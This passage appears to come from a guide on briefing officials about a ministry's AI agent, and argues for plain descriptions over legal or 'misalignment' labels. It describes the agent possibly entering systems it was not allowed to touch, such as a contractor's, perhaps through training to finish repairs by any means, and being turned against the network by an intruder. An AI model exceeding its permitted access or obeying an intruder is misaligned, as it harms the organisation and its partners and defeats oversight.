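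The sentences based on the two legal texts aren't legal findings, because the ministry's agent might not meet the conditions in either text. They also show why an official should be careful about using a legal category to describe a routine problem. Staff could know exactly how to stop the agent and still not notice until after it had entered a contractor's system.

A plain description is more useful than any of the short versions: "An intruder could turn the agent against our network, and even without an intruder, it may enter systems we haven't allowed it to touch." This takes longer to say, but an official can understand it without knowing nuclear or AI vocabulary. It also leads to the practical questions of how the ministry will check who is giving the agent instructions and what will physically or technically stop the agent from entering other systems.

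The plain sentence doesn't explain why the agent oversteps. If the staff find a likely cause in its records, the briefer can add that training seems to have taught it to finish repairs by any available means, or that a faulty setting gave it the wrong list of machines. Otherwise, the briefer can say that the cause is still unknown. Calling the problem "misalignment" would go beyond what the staff have found, and calling it a "malfunction" might too.
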